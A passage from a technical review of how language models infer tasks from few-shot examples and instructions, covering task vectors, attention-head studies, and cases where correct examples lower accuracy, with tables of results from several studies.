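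Some of InstructGPT's mistakes were rules that fit many examples but not the whole task. For turning singular nouns into plurals, it wrote "Add 's' to the end of each word", which works for "cat" but not for "box". GPT-3, by contrast, often wrote only "The friend's output was:", which continues the story without describing the task. Its low score is a poor measure of how well it inferred the original task, because it may have failed to infer that it should write an instruction.

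In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) removed the ambiguity. Each test item has seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and a hidden rule uses up to four of them to determine the label. For example, an item might be positive only if its second attribute is high and its fifth is low. The researchers told the models how the conditions combined, gave them 100 or 200 labeled examples, and checked that only one rule of the permitted kind fitted them all.

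Four instruction-tuned models with 24 to 72 billion weights predicted the labels of new items with 67% to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But the rules they generated were only 50% to 63% accurate on the same items, and no model generated a fully correct rule more than 6% of the time. On average, the models listed about seven attributes as relevant, nearly all of those available.

The examples identified the rule, so ambiguity cannot explain these errors. The models' predictions were better than the rules they stated, so it is less clear what the stated rules reveal about how the models made their predictions. A model might, for instance, compare a new item with similar examples without forming a rule it could put into words. Its description of the task would then be weak evidence about the task it is doing.

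When the researchers supplied the relevant attributes and their permitted levels, recovery rose to between 81% and 100% for rules that joined conditions with "and" or "or". This is a modest result, because the attributes and levels make up the entire rule. Adding one unnecessary level to each condition lowered recovery in 11 of 12 cases. The models often failed to use the examples to correct a slightly wrong description.

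Training helped much more than asking the models to reason step by step, which did not reliably improve the stated rules. Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to state rules and to predict labels. On rules that require a minimum number of conditions to hold, the share of its stated rules that were fully correct rose from 0% to 97%, and its prediction accuracy rose from 64% to 98%. When it was trained only to state rules, it stated them almost as well, but its prediction accuracy was 50%. A model can learn to describe a task without learning to do it when asked for an answer directly.

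Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction*, trained a vision-language model to state the rule before answering. Its accuracy rose from 74.8% to 93.1% on problems that required inferring an arithmetic operation. Two reasoning models of the same size scored 78.3% and 79.4%, which suggests that the focus on rules helped beyond ordinary reasoning. However, the training data included arithmetic expressions, so practice with similar problems may explain part of the gain.

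### A description that may be wrong

The easiest way to settle an ambiguous set of examples is often to describe the task, but a description can also be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues tested how well models weigh the two kinds of evidence. Their prompts list numbers scattered around an unknown average and ask for the next number. Some prompts also describe the average, for example by stating that it is probably close to 510. The best estimate is

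(c × described average + n × average of the examples) / (c + n)

where n is the number of examples and c is the number of examples that would be as precise as the description. If a description with c = 36 gives 510 and four examples average 560, the estimate is

(36 × 510 + 4 × 560) / 40 = 515

With a vaguer description (c = 4), it would be 535. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and Gemma 4 31B relied less on a very precise description if the prompt presented it as vague, much as an ideal reasoner would.

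In a harder test, the prompt stated that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong. If the description gives 510 but four examples average 800, the description is almost certainly wrong, because chance alone would rarely move their average by more than about 60.

Such a description was worth about five examples to an ideal reasoner, but only 0.3 to one that gave the description a 90% chance of being right regardless of the examples. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 got the full value from it, and Claude Haiku 5.5 got about two thirds. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 got the value of only about one example. Since the prompts contained the same information, this shortfall came from neglect of evidence rather than ambiguity.

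Nguyen and colleagues recommend including examples with any instruction that may be wrong, so that the model can check the instruction against them. Conversely, an instruction can clarify ambiguous examples. If a model can judge the bets in Hindsight Neglect, adding a sentence about expected value or an example of a good bet that lost would point it to the intended rule.

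## Finding and changing the inferred task inside the model

A base model given only "Donald Trump, label:" may continue with "President" when the user wanted "Male". Both labels are reasonable, and nothing in the prompt favors either. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning*, use this case to argue that, without examples, a model's internal state holds information for many tasks. They argue that examples help by removing the information the intended task does not need.

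The internal state is a long list of numbers that the model keeps for each position in the text and updates at every layer. The next word depends on the state at the last position, which here is the colon, so researchers can filter that state, or copy it into another prompt, and see how the answer changes.

### Filtering the state

Cho and colleagues inserted a filter at the last position in one layer:

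new state = old state × C × E

where C compresses the state to a few numbers and E expands it to its original length. They left the model's weights alone and trained only the filter, using 2,048 inputs with correct labels and no examples in the prompts. Beyond the filter, the last position could no longer read the rest of the prompt, so anything the model used about a review had to pass through it.

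With no examples and no filter, Llama 3.2-1B scored 4.5% on the SST-2 movie reviews under open decoding. Even a filter that compressed the 2,048 numbers in its hidden state to two raised accuracy considerably. The filter was the same for every review, so the information about whether a particular review was favorable must already have been in the hidden state.

"Removal" may not fully describe what the filter does. Cho and colleagues retrained it so that the model would answer "A" and "B" instead of "positive" and "negative". Accuracy was 88% when they retrained both parts, 84% when they retrained only E, and 0% when they retrained only C. So C seems to select the information about sentiment, and E seems to turn it into a word. Deleting information could hardly make a model write "A" for a good review, so E must also add information about which words to use.

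No filter did better than the unfiltered model when the task was to name a country's capital. Cho and colleagues suggest this is because each country has its own capital, so the model cannot discard what distinguishes one country from another. A filter did help when the task was to name a person's profession, since many people share the same one.

Most of the prompts were also less open than "Donald Trump, label:". The review prompts ended in "sentiment:", which practically names the task, so a model that wrote "good" would have understood it and still lost the point. These are average accuracies over six classification datasets:

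| Prompt | Llama 3.2-1B | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 1.0% | 7.7% |
| Instruction | 13.3% | 28.3% |
| Instruction that lists the labels | 24.1% | 24.3% |
| 8 examples | 71.0% | 77.6% |
| 8 examples with random labels | 64.3% | 61.1% |
| 8 examples that never show the right label | 14.5% | 21.7% |

Hiding the right label reduced accuracy far more than randomizing the labels, which again suggests that much of the benefit of examples comes from the label words. In one dataset, the task is to classify sentences as objective or subjective. All six models that Cho and colleagues tested scored exactly 0% on it with an instruction that listed both labels, but 61% to 80% with eight examples. Like GPT-3's zero on Word-in-Context, the 0% scores seem to reflect a problem with the form of the answer more than a failure to recognize the task.

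### How examples change the state

To see whether ordinary examples have a similar effect to the filter, Cho and colleagues collected the last-position states from many prompts and calculated two measures:

eccentricity = variance along the main direction / total variance

covariance flux = total variance after the filter / total variance before it

Eccentricity is high when the states differ mostly along a single line, which suggests that the model has dropped other information. Covariance flux is high when the trained filter keeps most of the differences, so it indicates whether the model has kept the right information.

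In the later layers of Llama 3.2-1B, eccentricity and covariance flux generally rose as the number of examples grew. On SST-2, eccentricity first dipped and then climbed to about 60%, while covariance flux stopped rising at about the same number of examples as accuracy did. However, written instructions raised accuracy without changing either measure much, so a model can get better at a task without this change in its state.

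Cho and colleagues then looked for attention heads that cause the change. They called a head a denoising head if turning it off lowered covariance flux, and they turned off all the heads for which this drop was more than 5%. As a control, they turned off equal numbers of randomly chosen heads. All the prompts had eight examples.

| Model | Right label among the examples? | All heads on | Denoising heads off | Random heads off |
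|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | Yes | 73.4% | 56.5% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | No | 14.5% | 1.1% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3-8B | Yes | 80.5% | 75.1% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3-8B | No | 21.7% | 7.5% | 18.9% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Yes | 76.4% | 70.3% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | No | 23.5% | 11.6% | 26.8% |

The denoising heads mattered most, in relative terms, when the examples lacked the right label. Cho and colleagues' explanation is that induction heads, which find a similar earlier passage and copy what came next, can't help when the right label is nowhere in the prompt. Without denoising heads, the smallest model lost nearly all its accuracy on such prompts. The other two kept between a third and a half of theirs, possibly because the researchers had searched only some of their layers for denoising heads. The researchers' general conclusion that accuracy nearly disappears without these heads is therefore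 true only of the smallest model.

### Copying a task from one prompt to another

Research on task vectors, which began in 2023, offers a more direct test of whether the state contains the task. Peak inverse rank only checks whether the task's name is readable in the state, whereas a task vector has to make the model do the task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) introduced the method in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. It starts with an ordinary few-shot prompt:

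```
France → Paris
Japan → Tokyo
Egypt →
```

The experimenter runs the model on this prompt up to a middle layer and copies the state at the last arrow. Next comes a prompt with no examples:

```
Brazil →
```

At the same layer, the experimenter replaces the state at this arrow with the copied one, and the remaining layers compute the output from there. If the model writes "Brasília", the copied state must have carried the task of naming the capital. If it writes "Cairo", the state carried only the answer to the old query.

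Todd and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vector from attention heads instead of the whole state. They gave the model prompts with scrambled labels and looked for heads that could bring back the right answer when they inserted those heads' usual outputs. The vector is the sum of the outputs of the best heads, averaged over many prompts for the task:

function vector = Σ (average output of each selected head)
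new state = old state + α × function vector

where α sets the strength. Adding a vector for antonyms can make a model give the opposite of a word without seeing any examples.

Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, compared both methods on 18 simple text tasks, including translation and naming capitals, using five models with 2.8 to 12 billion weights. Average accuracy was 12.5% with no examples, 48.2% with Todd and colleagues' vector and 75.8% with Hendel and colleagues' vector, which is a copied state. Ordinary prompts averaged 64.3% with one example and 86.8% with five, so the copied state helped more than one example did but less than five did.

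These results are strong evidence that a model can represent a task in a compact form that works on new inputs, but they don't show whether that form contains only the task. The state copied from the capital prompt could also encode that the answer should be a single capitalized word, which would also raise accuracy.

### Heads for the label set and heads for the right label

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* tries to separate these contributions in classification. The model has an output vector for every word in its vocabulary, and it favors words whose vectors point in a similar direction to its final state. The study scores each attention head by how its output relates to the vectors for the labels:

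recognition score = size of the head's output along the label directions

learning score = average push toward the right label and away from each wrong one / recognition score

An attention head that promotes "positive" and "negative" equally has a high recognition score but a learning score of about zero. In Llama 3-8B, the top recognition heads attended more to the labels in the examples, while the top learning heads attended mainly to the query.

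The researchers turned off the top 3% of each kind of head on seven datasets, with eight examples in the prompt. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were permitted labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed too. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30% but the share of permitted labels fell by only about 10%, so the model was still giving labels but choosing the wrong ones more often. These errors resemble two parts of Long and colleagues' split, answers outside the label space and failures of discrimination.

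Two further tests support the separation between learning heads and recognition heads. When the researchers scrambled the letters in the example texts, turning off the learning heads had little effect, since the examples no longer contained a usable mapping to learn. Turning off the recognition heads also had little effect when the researchers replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as 0 and 1.

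The test with arbitrary labels also shows how narrow this kind of recognition is. Sorting reviews into 0 and 1 is still sentiment classification, as with Pan and colleagues' abstract labels, so the heads should still have mattered if they represented the task of judging sentiment. They seem instead to represent the original set of label words. This is close to Pan and colleagues' narrow definition of recognition, but not to the failure in which a model answers "President" instead of "Male".

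Adding the outputs of the recognition heads to prompts without examples restored accuracy to about its few-shot level, while adding the outputs of the learning heads helped less. The researchers' main conclusion is that models do badly without examples mainly because they fail to recognize the task. But the result would be the same if the models understood the task and did not know which labels to use. When the model had to write a positive or negative movie review, a task with no fixed labels, the learning heads' outputs helped more.

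The recognition heads also overlap heavily with induction heads, whereas Cho and colleagues found that their denoising heads rarely do. Denoising heads look more like learning heads in that they attend mainly to the query. The components that appear to identify the task therefore depend on whether researchers define the task by its label words or by the information it needs from the input.

### How several examples combine

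If the state contains an inferred task, several examples must somehow contribute to it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, found that the contributions nearly add. They measured the function vector of a whole prompt, then restricted what the last position could see to one example and the query and measured the vector again. Repeating this for every example gave

vector for the prompt ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

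where vᵢ is the vector from example i and wᵢ is its weight. The weighted sum pointed in nearly the same direction as the real vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means identical. Injected into prompts without examples, it also had most of the real vector's effect on accuracy.

The attention weights matter when some examples are ambiguous. In a past-tense task, for instance, "cut → cut" also fits copying the word, while "go → went" does not. Wang and colleagues tested prompts with ten examples, three of them unambiguous. In the normal model, those three received 61% of the relevant heads' attention to the examples. When the researchers blocked attention between examples, the share fell to 32%, close to the 30% that an even split would give.

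So reading the examples together helps the model pick out the informative ones, but the seven ambiguous examples still received 39% of the attention. Although they favor neither task, they can dilute the signal from the other three in a weighted sum. This is one way a model could remain unsure of the task even when the examples determine it.

### Task signals as probabilities

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, checked more directly whether task signals behave like Bayesian probabilities. They trained small models from scratch on artificial data, which made the correct probabilities easy to calculate. In one experiment, each sequence came from repeated rolls of one of three biased dice, and the model had to predict the next roll. Its state was approximately

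state ≈ average state + Σ βₖ × (vector for die k) + part for the latest roll

where the coefficients β add up to 1. As the rolls accumulated, each coefficient closely followed the probability that the sequence came from that die. If the rolls so far made the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the state was close to a mixture of the three vectors in those proportions.

Yan and colleagues also set the coefficients to values they chose. The model's predictions moved toward the corresponding mixture of dice, and the gap between the two, measured by KL divergence, fell from 0.11 to 0.03. In these small models, the coefficients therefore influence the predictions as well as reflecting the evidence.

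If its training data was varied enough, the same model could also handle dice it had not seen in training, but it used a different part of the state for them. Removing the part with the known task vectors eliminated the benefit of context for the three main dice but only 12% of it for new ones. Removing another part, nearly at right angles to the first, eliminated 96% of the benefit for new dice and 4% for the main ones. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, also found separate circuits in small models for identifying a known source and for using the statistics of the prompt itself. These results separate task recognition from task learning about as cleanly as any so far, but in models far simpler than a commercial language model.

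The evidence from a full-sized model is weaker. Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements by one of three fictional people and measured each person's coefficient. The coefficient for the right person rose from one third to 0.95. A Bayesian reasoner's confidence would move the same way, but nobody knows the correct probabilities for these prompts. Yan and colleagues also did not change the coefficients to see whether the model's answers would change with them. The description also failed in one of their artificial tasks, where the model had to track a long sequence of brackets.

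### Finding an answer and writing it

A model can get better at choosing among the possible answers and still write none of them. Ding and colleagues showed this with Idefics2, a model that answers questions about images. They used labeled questions to train two vectors for each task, then added them to the model's input. The readout vector changes the last position of the prompt and the words that introduce the answer. The context vector changes the rest, including the image and the question.

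Each vector was tested alone on 1,000 new prompts from each of two benchmarks, VQAv2 and OK-VQA. The prompts contained no examples. With only the context vector, the right answer ranked first among the task's possible answers more often, by 10 percentage points on VQAv2 and 14 on OK-VQA. But the model wrote the right answer for only 0.3% of VQAv2 prompts and 10.5% of OK-VQA prompts, because some other text was usually more probable. Adding the readout vector made the model answer, and the two vectors together gave the best results on both measures.

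Restricted scoring would have shown a clear improvement from the context vector and hidden this problem. The readout vector got the model to answer in the right form but left it biased toward "yes". With that vector alone, the model wrongly answered "yes" to 45% of the yes-or-no questions whose right answer was "no". The context vector reduced this to 26%, while accuracy on the questions whose right answer was "yes" stayed near 80%.

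Ding and colleagues also used the logit lens on the 18 text tasks, again without examples. In 15% of the prompts, the first token of the right answer ranked first in one of the later layers but not in the output. Average accuracy was only 12.5%, so this happened in about one in six failures. The true share may be higher because the logit lens can miss information, but in most failures it did not detect a right answer that the last layers then lost.

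Rules in a prompt can have the same problem. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, ran three models on pairs of prompts that differed only in the rule. They added the difference between the two internal states to the run with the altered rule, which restored the behavior the original rule called for in 98% of cases on average, compared with 8% and 15% for two control changes. A model's internal state can therefore contain usable information about a rule.

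But Chen and colleagues found that such a trace does not guarantee that the model will follow the rule. The rule's signal has to be strong enough at the words where the model chooses between possible answers. They report that wrong choices could reverse once that signal outweighed the competing ones. In such cases, the model has the information about what to do, and a clearer task description might help only by strengthening the signal.

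### Repairing prompts that fail

If accuracy collapses when an experimenter turns off some attention heads, the model evidently needs those heads for the task. But when the model fails with all its heads on, the cause may be something else. To explain ordinary few-shot errors, an experimenter has to start with prompts that already fail and find out what makes them succeed.

Most of the repairs described so far used prompts without examples, which often fail because they don't specify the task. In other experiments, the researchers first damaged the prompts. For example, Todd and colleagues scrambled the labels, and Liu patched activations into prompts with eight identical labels. These repairs show that a missing or damaged task signal can cause errors, but not how often it does so when the examples are varied and correct.

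One of Ding and colleagues' experiments comes closer, because they added their two vectors to prompts that already had a correct example. Across the 18 text tasks, GPT-J scored 63.6%, Pythia-6.9B 65.0% and LLaMA-7B 67.8% with one example and no vectors. With the vectors added, they scored 92.4%, 91.8% and 92.5%.

The vectors hold only about 8,000 numbers in models of this size, and the test used new queries, so the vectors could not have supplied most of the answers. The models must have been able to do the tasks already. It is less clear whether they lacked information about which task was intended, what form the answer should take, or both, since one example often fits several tasks and may not make the form clear. Training on up to 256 labeled queries could have taught the vectors both. Fifteen ordinary examples did nearly as well, with averages of about 91%, so more examples would also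 have fixed most of the errors that the vectors fixed.

A better test would be to insert a task vector from a successful few-shot prompt into a failing prompt for the same task. The experimenter could compare its effect with that of a vector from a different task that uses the same labels. If only the vector from the right task helped, the failure very likely came from task recognition. If both helped equally, the model had probably failed to pick up the label words.

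Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, repaired some errors in prompts with four correct examples. (This is a different Wang from the one who studied how examples add up.) The prompts contain pairs of numbers, each with the label A or B, and the model has to infer the rule:

```
3,5,A
1,2,B
4,5,A
2,3,B
6,3,
```

Here the hidden rule gives A if the two numbers add up to more than 7, so the answer is A. Wang tested three Pythia models, with 410 million to 1.4 billion weights, on two families of such rules. Some of the attention heads that respond to the labels in the examples supported the right answer, and others suppressed it. He identified the suppressing heads on one set of prompts and turned them off on another.

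Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family. The largest gain was from 54.6% to 61.4%, or 34 more correct answers out of 500. In that case, the two groups of heads had almost canceled each other out. Turning off the supporting heads lowered the log odds of the right answer by 0.25, turning off the suppressing heads raised them by 0.29, and turning off both left them unchanged.

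This is good evidence that some natural few-shot errors come from signals inside the model that oppose the right answer, but the repair is small and specific to the task. Even with the repair, the model did not do much better than guessing. Heads that suppressed right answers on one of the number tasks supported right answers on an antonym task, so permanently removing these heads could hurt performance on other tasks.

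Ambiguous prompts may also have caused some of the errors. The sample prompt above fits another of the four rules in its family, which gives A if the second number is greater than 3. Under that rule, the answer to the query is B. A head that pushes the model toward B on this prompt counts as suppressing the right answer, although the examples support both answers equally.

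## Correct examples that lower accuracy

Examples can make a capable model perform worse even when they are correct and the task is obvious. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that few-shot prompts consistently lowered the performance of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and recommends that users instead describe the problem directly and specify the output format.

DeepSeek gives no figures to support its advice against including examples in R1's prompts. It removed the examples from three benchmarks that normally include them, because worked solutions might hurt R1. On DROP, a reading test, it kept three examples, and R1 scored 92.2, higher than the five other models in the comparison. R1 can therefore do well with examples in its prompt, but without a zero-shot score to compare, this result doesn't refute the advice.

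Failure to recognize the task is an unlikely cause of such losses. A competition math problem states what to find, so a model doesn't need examples to identify the task, and a correct example should not obscure it. A narrower mistake is still possible, in which the model correctly treats the task as solving a problem but solves the wrong one.

### Worked solutions to similar problems

Poor examples might explain DeepSeek's experience, because few-shot benchmarks often use short solutions that people wrote for weaker models. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested this with long solutions written by R1. For each query, they retrieved the most similar problems from a bank of 114,000 solved ones. They ran five reasoning models with up to 32 billion weights on AIME 2025, a 30-problem mathematics competition for American high school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of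 graduate-level science questions.

Accuracy fell for every model on both tests, and it fell further with more examples. On AIME, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, one example lowered it by 1% to 5%, and three by 4% to 8%. The smallest AIME loss is at most about two problems, but chance alone is unlikely to lower every model's accuracy. Two of the models had learned to reason from R1's solutions, so an unfamiliar style in the examples cannot explain their losses.

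Wang and colleagues propose two causes. A model may mistake a query that looks similar to an example for the same problem and copy the example's steps, or it may fail to apply a useful strategy from the example to the query. They illustrate both causes with individual cases but do not count how often each occurs.

Wang and colleagues' main case of copying is weaker evidence than it looks. The example in the prompt asked for two four-digit numbers, made from the digits 1 to 8, with the smallest possible difference, and its solution split the digits into two groups with sums of about 18. The query asked how many eight-digit numbers that use each of those digits once are divisible by 22. The model concluded that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions must each add up to 18. Wang and colleagues attribute this to copying, but the conclusion is correct and follows from the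 test for divisibility by 11, so the model could have reached it without the example.

However, that conclusion is correct. A multiple of 22 is also a multiple of 11, so the two sums must differ by a multiple of 11. They add up to 36, so their difference must also be even, which leaves 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need sums of 29 and 7, but four different digits from this set add up to at least 10, so both sums must be 18. The model may have copied the 18 without deriving it, but its error must be in another step, such as not requiring the last digit to be even.

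A problem about 16 chairs in a row is more convincing. The query ruled out any arrangement with three consecutive occupied chairs. The example had ruled out any two adjacent occupied chairs, and the model applied that rule to the query. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure to carry over a strategy, because the model should have listed the forbidden patterns as the example did. It could equally be imitation, since the model copied the example's restriction instead of using the query's. Under both explanations, the model correctly identified the kind of task.

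In a third case, the example showed how to calculate how far a particle travels before it decays. The solution took the particle's lifetime at rest, lengthened it to account for the particle's speed, and then calculated the distance. On a similar query, the model left out the adjustment for speed. It hadn't misidentified the task or copied anything, and it might have made the same mistake without an example.

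The length of the prompt may also have lowered accuracy. The reasoning in an AIME example averaged 6,142 tokens, so three examples would take up more than 18,000. Wang and colleagues set a limit of about 32,000 tokens. If that covered both the prompt and the answer, the models had at most about 14,000 left for a hard problem, whereas DeepSeek allowed R1 up to 32,768 for its answers alone. Replacing the examples with irrelevant text of the same length would show how much of the drop comes from length.

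### Removing the example before the answer

An example in the prompt can affect both a model's written reasoning and its final answer:

P(reasoning, answer | question, examples) = P(reasoning | question, examples) × P(answer | question, reasoning, examples)

Wang and colleagues had models write their reasoning with one example in view, then removed the example before asking for the answer. Models were more accurate than when the example stayed in place but less accurate than with no example, so some of the harm must already have been in the reasoning.

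The full remedy, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), keeps the example's solution out of the final prompt. The model compares the example problem with the query, notes which of the example's methods might apply, and then solves the query using only the comparison and those notes. An extended version, I2S+, also has the model check and revise its reasoning. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2025 and includes a simpler method that uses no examples and takes the most common of several independent answers.

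| Model | No examples | I2S | Vote of 3 | I2S+ | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0% | 48.0% | 46.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0% | 54.0% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0% | 41.3% | 39.3% | 42.7% | 44.7% |

The first two are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. I2S beat a vote among three answers, which uses a similar number of attempts, by less than one problem out of 30. I2S+ did slightly worse than a vote among 32. On GPQA, I2S+ beat the 32-answer vote for two of the three models. The remedy removes the harm, but most of its gain could come from the extra attempts rather than from the examples. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, gained the most from I2S. Its AIME score rose from 34% to 48%.

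### Contrary results, and how scoring could explain them

A few months earlier, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, had found that examples usually helped reasoning models. They tested small models trained on R1's output, including the same 7-billion-weight one, on six sets of mathematics problems. These are their results on AIME 2024:

| Number of examples | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
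|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 13.3% | 23.3% | 36.7% | 56.7% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 10.0% | 20.0% | 23.3% | 30.0% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 20.0% | 33.0% | 43.3% |

In Ge and colleagues' tests, one example worked best for three models and tied with four examples for the 7-billion-parameter model. Adding a second example greatly lowered the larger models' accuracy, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that more examples do more harm. The two studies disagree mainly about the effect of the first example.

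The scores without examples are suspiciously low. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 42% of AIME 2025 in Wang and colleagues' test but only 6.7% of AIME 2024 here, and even its best score with examples was 23.3%. The exams have different problems, but such a large gap suggests that something was wrong with the zero-shot setup.

The prompt contained only "Question:", the problem and "Answer:". Ge and colleagues also made the models choose the most probable token at every step, a setting that *DeepSeek-R1* warns makes long answers more repetitive. On MATH, a set of competition problems, many zero-shot answers contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning. On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter model rechecked its work an average of 414 times per problem without examples and fewer than three times with five. Without examples, the models seem to have often answered too soon or got stuck in a loop,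 and the examples seem to have given them a better pattern to follow.

Adding "Let's think step by step" often helped nearly as much as adding examples. On MATH, it raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 42.3% to 75.6%, compared with 79.0% for five examples. That sentence contains no information about the task, so failure to recognize the task cannot explain most of the accuracy the model was missing on MATH. A Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters did much better than the others on AIME without examples, but its accuracy fell from 36.7% to 23.3% when Ge and colleagues added five. The examples may therefore have helped mainly where the zero-shot prompt had failed.

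Scoring errors can also make examples seem to improve a model's reasoning when they don't. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found one in widely used software for GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems. The prompt called for a boxed answer, but the program scored the last number in the output. If a model boxed the right answer, 6, and then added that the grove now had 21 trees, the program would take 21 as its answer and mark it wrong. Examples that ended with "the answer is" avoided this problem.

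In general,

measured accuracy = share solved × share of correct answers that the program reads

Suppose a model solves 90% of the math problems without examples, but the scoring program can read only 80% of its correct answers. Its score is 72%. If examples lower the share solved to 85% but make 98% of the correct answers readable, the score rises by about 11 points to 83.3%, even though the model solves fewer problems.

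After Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring, recent instruction-tuned models usually did at least as well with no examples as with eight. Examples with solutions written by R1 worked better than traditional ones but rarely beat using no examples. Some older or weaker models, such as LLaMA-2-7B, still improved considerably with examples, so the examples helped them with more than the format of their answers.

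Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore the examples. Replacing half the tokens in the examples with "XXX" barely affected Qwen2.5-72B, for instance. But adding examples can cause many new errors even when overall accuracy barely changes. On GSM8K, giving LLaMA-3.1-8B eight examples corrected 92 of its zero-shot errors and introduced 91 new ones. Some of these changes may have little to do with the examples' content, since changing the layout alone can also alter answers.

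### Altered examples that are still correct

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, changed examples on purpose while keeping them correct. In their sentiment test, based on SST-2, they edited a sentence so that its meaning reversed and updated the label to match:

```
I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful. → positive
I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful. → negative
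```

Every example and query came with an instruction that named the task and its two labels, and the models could answer only with one of those labels. As a control, the researchers replaced the example sentences with neutral facts, such as that the sun rises in the east. The table gives accuracy on unaltered queries, with 32 examples in the prompt.

| Model | No examples | Ordinary examples | All altered | All neutral |
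|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.3% | 100.0% | 87.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

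Larger models generally lost less accuracy, and the largest recent ones lost almost none. When Qiu and colleagues altered only half of the examples, even Llama-2-7B scored 95.0%.

Qiu and colleagues argue that the models still recognized the task, since neutral sentences lowered accuracy far less. This result rules out general confusion about whether the task is sentiment analysis, but a model can recognize the task and still apply the wrong rule. If sentences containing "wonderful" are all labeled "negative", the examples fit both "judge the whole sentence" and "reverse the usual meaning of the adjective". As in Hindsight Neglect, the two rules give different answers to the query. The intended task is stated in the prompt, so the prompt is not truly ambiguous, and a model that relies on the adjective is ignoring good evidence.

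Another explanation is that the model copies the label of a similar example. It may label "This film is wonderful" as "negative" because the sentence closely resembles an example with that label. Qiu and colleagues found that accuracy fell less at low rates of alteration when they made the altered sentences less like the originals, which favors this explanation. A bias toward one label could also have contributed.

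The researchers also tested the models on altered queries, which gave a more surprising result:

| Model | No examples | Ordinary examples | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.6% | 48.0% | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.1% | 37.3% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5% | 46.1% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 58.2% | 39.2% | 15.8% |

Llama-2-7B labeled most of the "can't say" sentences correctly without examples, but it did no better than chance after 32 ordinary, correct examples. Copying labels from similar sentences or relying on the adjective could explain this drop. Neither explanation fits Qwen3.5-2B, which did even worse when the examples matched the queries. Gemma 4 2B showed the same pattern, and the cause is unknown.

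On two reasoning tasks, Qiu and colleagues added distractions to the examples but kept the original answers. For logic puzzles, they inserted irrelevant facts and shuffled the premises of eight examples. On the hardest puzzles, Qwen2.5-14B scored 56.5% with no examples, 74.5% with ordinary ones and 67.6% with altered ones, so the altered examples were still much better than none. For Gemma 4 31B, even ordinary examples lowered accuracy slightly, from 87.3% to 85.9%.

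In one experiment, researchers added irrelevant numbers to example arithmetic word problems, such as the weight of some marbles when the question asked how many there were. With 16 altered examples, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on complex problems fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions did not get worse. On simple problems, the 70-billion-parameter version lost 6.4 points and the 13-billion-parameter version lost none. The worked solutions correctly ignored the extra numbers, so the examples did not teach a wrong method, but accuracy alone doesn't show what went wrong.

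### Separating content from length

Adding examples makes a prompt much longer. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) offers a way to separate the effect of this added length on the model's internal state from the effect of the examples themselves. Ovcharov gave 12 open models 204 Ukrainian news articles to sort into seven topics. In the ten models that gave usable answers, examples raised accuracy by an average of about 24 points. Part of this gain probably came from showing the models what form the answers should take, since Mistral 7B scored only 6.9% without examples, about half of what guessing would give if the topics were equally common. On 196 Ukrainian court cases, the average gain was only 3.4 points.

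Ovcharov was interested in the idea that examples do harm by pushing a model's internal state away from the right answer. For each model, he measured how far the state moved from its zero-shot position after real examples, and then after random text of the same length:

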